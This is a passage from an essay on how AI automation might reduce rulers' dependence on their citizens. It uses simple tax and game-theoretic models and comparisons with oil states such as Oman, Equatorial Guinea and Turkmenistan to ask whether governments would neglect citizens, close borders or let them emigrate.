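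No ruler can yet do without workers, so the argument starts from a forecast that one eventually could. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect growth to create new kinds of work, much as displaced farm labourers eventually found other jobs. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that physical work may also take longer to automate than office work. In that case, a ruler would still need builders, nurses and infantry for some time after he no longer needed accountants.

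People could also keep their jobs and still lose their importance to the state. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. They take over everything essential to growth, but people may keep some other work because, in Fortune's (2026) summary, it is not important enough to be worth automating. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

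Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers earn 60, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. It collects 30, including 18 from workers. If automation raises output to 10,000 and workers' earnings to 100, the government collects 30 from workers, but its total revenue rises to 3,000. If every worker then emigrated and the machines kept running, it would lose 1 per cent of its revenue, compared with at least 60 per cent before automation.

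### Which governments would AI make rich?

The second step, that revenue comes from AI, is more plausible for some states than for others. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. OECD governments still get about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages.

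China and the United Arab Emirates have AI companies and large data centres to tax, but Belarus and Cuba have very little of either. Suppose a firm in Minsk replaces 100 accountants, who earn a total of 1 million and pay 200,000 in tax, with an American AI service costing 300,000. The firm's profit rises by 700,000. With a 20 per cent profits tax, the government collects 140,000 more from the firm but loses 200,000 from the accountants, and most of the 300,000 goes abroad. Automation would make this government poorer and give it more reason to stop the remaining taxpayers from leaving.

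### What does a ruler lose when someone leaves?

Work and tax are only part of what a ruler loses when a subject leaves, and he also gains something:

| What changes when she leaves | Effect on the ruler | What automation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Her work | Loss | Removes it where machines can do her job |
| Her taxes | Loss | Shrinks it as income moves from wages to AI |
| Her service as a soldier, or her children's | Loss | Shrinks it, though robots may lag behind software |
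| Prestige | Loss | Leaves it |
| What she knows and could report about others | Loss | Shrinks it if software can watch people instead |
| Her use as a hostage for relatives abroad | Loss | Leaves it |
| The cost of her schooling, health care and pension | Gain | Leaves it, but her taxes no longer cover it |
| The trouble she might cause | Gain | Shrinks it if machines can suppress protest |

For example, a woman might pay 8,000 a year in tax. The ruler might also value her at 1,000 as a potential soldier and 500 for prestige and as a hostage. If he spends 5,000 on services for her and expects her to cause 500 worth of trouble, he would lose 4,000 a year if she left. If automation reduces her taxes to 1,000 and her military value to nothing, he would gain 4,000 a year from her departure. East German pensioners were in roughly this position, and officials readily let them leave.

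But the ruler does not have to wait for her to leave. If he cuts her services from 5,000 to 1,000, her presence costs him nothing overall, and he has no reason to care whether she stays. The third step of the intelligence curse predicts this neglect, which would make her more eager to emigrate without putting any pressure on him.

### What if the government can close the border?

In Clark and colleagues' game, the government cannot stop a citizen from leaving, but the model can be extended to give it that option. Suppose the government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen with a credible threat to leave, and it can now prevent her from leaving, which reduces its payoff by *D*. If it does, she stays and keeps silent, and the government gets 1 + *L* − *D*, compared with *L* if it concedes and 1 if she leaves.

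It therefore prefers closing the border to conceding if *D* is below 1, and prefers closing it to letting her go if *D* is below *L*. It concedes only if *L* and *D* are both above 1. This matches the last two parts of the four-part test, since conceding costs 1 in this game. The table shows what it would do in five cases:

| Situation | *L* | *D* | If it concedes | If she leaves | If it closes the border | What it does |
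|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs her, and closure is expensive | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | Concedes |
| It needs her, and closure is cheap | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 | Closes the border |
| It hardly needs her, and closure is expensive | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | Lets her go |
| It hardly needs her, and closure is cheap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | Lets her go |
| It hardly needs her, and closure costs almost nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | Closes the border |

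These results assume that she can realistically protest. If protest is too dangerous, she would leave without protesting and the government would have no chance to concede, so it closes the border whenever *D* is below *L*. A government that thinks ahead would also consider taking nothing from her in the first place, so it would take what it wants and close the border only if *D* is below 1.

Automation lowers *L*, and digital exit controls lower *D*. Either change is enough to end the concession in the top row. A lower *L* favours indifference and a lower *D* favours closure, but neither can lead a government that was refusing concessions to make them.

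A citizen is much better off under a ruler who doesn't care whether she leaves than under one who closes the border. If the ruler doesn't care, she can still save herself by emigrating, provided another country admits her, although her departure does nothing for the people who stay.

In the game, *D* is the cost of holding one person, but a fence costs about the same however many people it keeps in. Suppose a fence costs 100 million a year and would hold 100,000 people who want to leave, which is 1,000 per person. A ruler who loses 500 from each departure would not build it. If he could instead use software and clerks to enforce exit bans for 50 per person, he would confine all 100,000, even though he has little need for any of them.

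### How do oil states treat people they don't need?

Oil states are the closest available test of the third step. *The Intelligence Curse* reports a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

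The comparison shows that rulers with plenty of oil don't always neglect their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, does not account for this when it lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, and he spent heavily on public services while his army fought it. He had reason to fear discontented subjects even though he did not need their taxes.

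The evidence on emigration is harder to interpret. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies can mostly travel freely, but few emigrate because the state offers them well-paid public jobs, cheap housing and free health care. This fits Sitaula's finding that autocracies relying on favours restrict exit less, but generous rulers may have little emigration to restrict. Nobody knows what the Gulf rulers would do if their citizens started leaving in large numbers.

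Foreigners do most of the work in the Gulf's private sector, and governments have restricted their departure more tightly than that of citizens. Until 2018, most foreign workers in Qatar needed their employer's permission to leave the country, while Qatari citizens, whom the state supported, could travel. Employers said they wanted to stop people from leaving with unpaid debts, but the rule also made it harder for workers the economy depended on to leave.

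Equatorial Guinea confined its people more tightly before it had oil. Francisco Macías Nguema, who ruled from independence in 1968 until 1979, forced people to work on cocoa plantations after the Nigerian labourers left, and had boats destroyed to prevent escapes. Perhaps a third of the population fled anyway. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him and still rules. Obiang's government has stopped some opponents from travelling, but it has not tried to seal the country since oil exports began in the 1990s. A smaller need for labour may be part of the reason, though Macías was also exceptionally violent and might have trapped people even if he hadn't needed their labour.

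Such states do not always become indifferent to emigration. Turkmenistan lives largely on natural gas, most of which it sells to China, yet Human Rights Watch has reported for years that it arbitrarily bans citizens from travelling. In 2018 exile media reported that officials were stopping people under 40 from boarding flights. The government still uses its people's labour, since it makes public employees pick cotton, and it may also fear what emigrants would say abroad. It already has police at every airport and tolerates little criticism of its methods, so *D* may be low enough for even a small loss from each departure to exceed it, as in the bottom row of the table.

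### Could people without jobs still frighten a ruler?

Oman's welfare state suggests that people can keep some bargaining power after a ruler stops needing their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this power will last. A ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later, AI surveillance could let him find rebels before they act, and autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that replacing soldiers and police with machines matters so much because a government has to avoid badly mistreating the communities it recruits them from, and because individual officers can refuse orders. The police in Leipzig held back in October 1989. An automated force would leave the decision to shoot to very few people, who might have no relatives among the protesters.

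But weapons don't always favour rulers. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it. When iron became available, armies could equip much of the population, and power and wealth spread more widely. Drones may also become cheap enough for rebels to buy. Von Knebel considers this possibility but notes that it would also give dangerous people destructive weapons. He finds little sign that countries with heavily armed citizens are more democratic.

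Automation also leaves a ruler dependent on the people who control his machines. If ten engineers can disable his drones, he has to fear them far more than he feared any ten soldiers. They could bargain for money or overthrow him, but they have no particular reason to ask for free elections. The fourth step therefore seems right for most people, but not for a small group close to the ruler.

Some autocrats may still choose to keep their subjects comfortable. Von Knebel suggests that autocracies that provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, could become the most stable kind because they would also have popular support. If automation made a state a hundred times richer, it could maintain its people's current standard of living with a hundredth of the share of its budget it spent before. People in such a country might have little wish to leave, but their comfort would last only as long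 as the ruler chose to pay for it.

### Where does the comparison with oil fail?

AI could reduce a ruler's need for his people more than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, and their rulers know the oil may run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, and Drago and Laine link this to its attempts to improve the treatment of women. A ruler who relied on AI would have no comparable reason to prepare for needing his people again.

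In other ways AI would be a less secure source of income than oil. Rulers sell oil mostly to foreign economies where people earn wages and buy things. If automation cut wages everywhere, fewer people could pay for what AI produced. Drago and Laine reply that states, companies and very rich people could trade with one another and largely ignore everybody else. Most rulers would also still depend on foreign chip suppliers.

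Oil makes labour less important only in the countries that have it, and for emigration this is its most important difference from AI. A poor man from Equatorial Guinea can look for work in Spain because Spanish employers still need workers. If AI replaced workers in Spain too, he would gain less by going and be less likely to get in. Suppose living abroad is worth 10 to him, the journey costs 2 and he has a 40 per cent chance of being admitted, so *E* is 0.4 × 10 − 2, or 2. If he could no longer find a job there, living abroad might be worth only 4. *E* would then be −0.4 even if Spain admitted as many people as before, and his threat to leave would no longer be credible.

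If automation made power depend on chips and electricity, governments would compete for those instead of for engineers. Drago and Laine warn that a state taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. Competition between governments would then reward rulers who spent less on people, the opposite of what Turgot expected. This assumes that people's welfare no longer adds much to a state's strength, which would be true only after very extensive automation.

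### What could keep people valuable to a ruler?

Citizens may be able to protect themselves if they secure political rights before automation makes them easy to ignore. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Clark and colleagues argue that resource income mainly prevents democracy from emerging and need not harm it where it already exists. They cite Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States, where voters could already hold governments to account when the money arrived. *Position* argues for passing taxes on AI use early, while governments still have a motive to care for their citizens.

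This is grounds for hope in democracies, but it helps people under an entrenched regime much less, because a ruler who cannot lose an election can repeal a tax or stop paying a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state gains power over people who live on its payments. If emigrants forfeit a payment of 20,000 a year, leaving costs them more, and the ruler can also threaten to stop paying anyone who protests.

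Shares might work better than payments. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes proposals for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an equity stake. If a citizen could sell her stake or take it abroad, other countries would have more reason to admit her, and the ruler might lose capital when she left. But an entrenched ruler would probably make citizens forfeit their stakes if they emigrated, which would discourage them from leaving just as the loss of a benefit would.

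The ruler might also want people for prestige. Kings have long liked to rule over many subjects, and a country that people are fleeing looks like a failure. Several governments with falling birth rates, including Russia's and China's, now pay people to have children. These payments are weak evidence that the governments value people for their own sake, because they also worry about a shortage of workers and soldiers.

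Some rulers care about their subjects out of patriotism, religion or ordinary kindness. A kind ruler may treat people well whether or not they can leave, so exit does little to restrain him. But a ruler who cares about his subjects may also refuse to let them leave. Louis XIV, for example, believed he was saving the souls of the Protestants he kept in France.

Automation would end a ruler's need for most people's work and taxes, but not his interest in them as hostages to use against relatives abroad, as symbols of his nation or as souls to save. He might still care if they left, but these interests would be more likely to make him close the border than govern them better.
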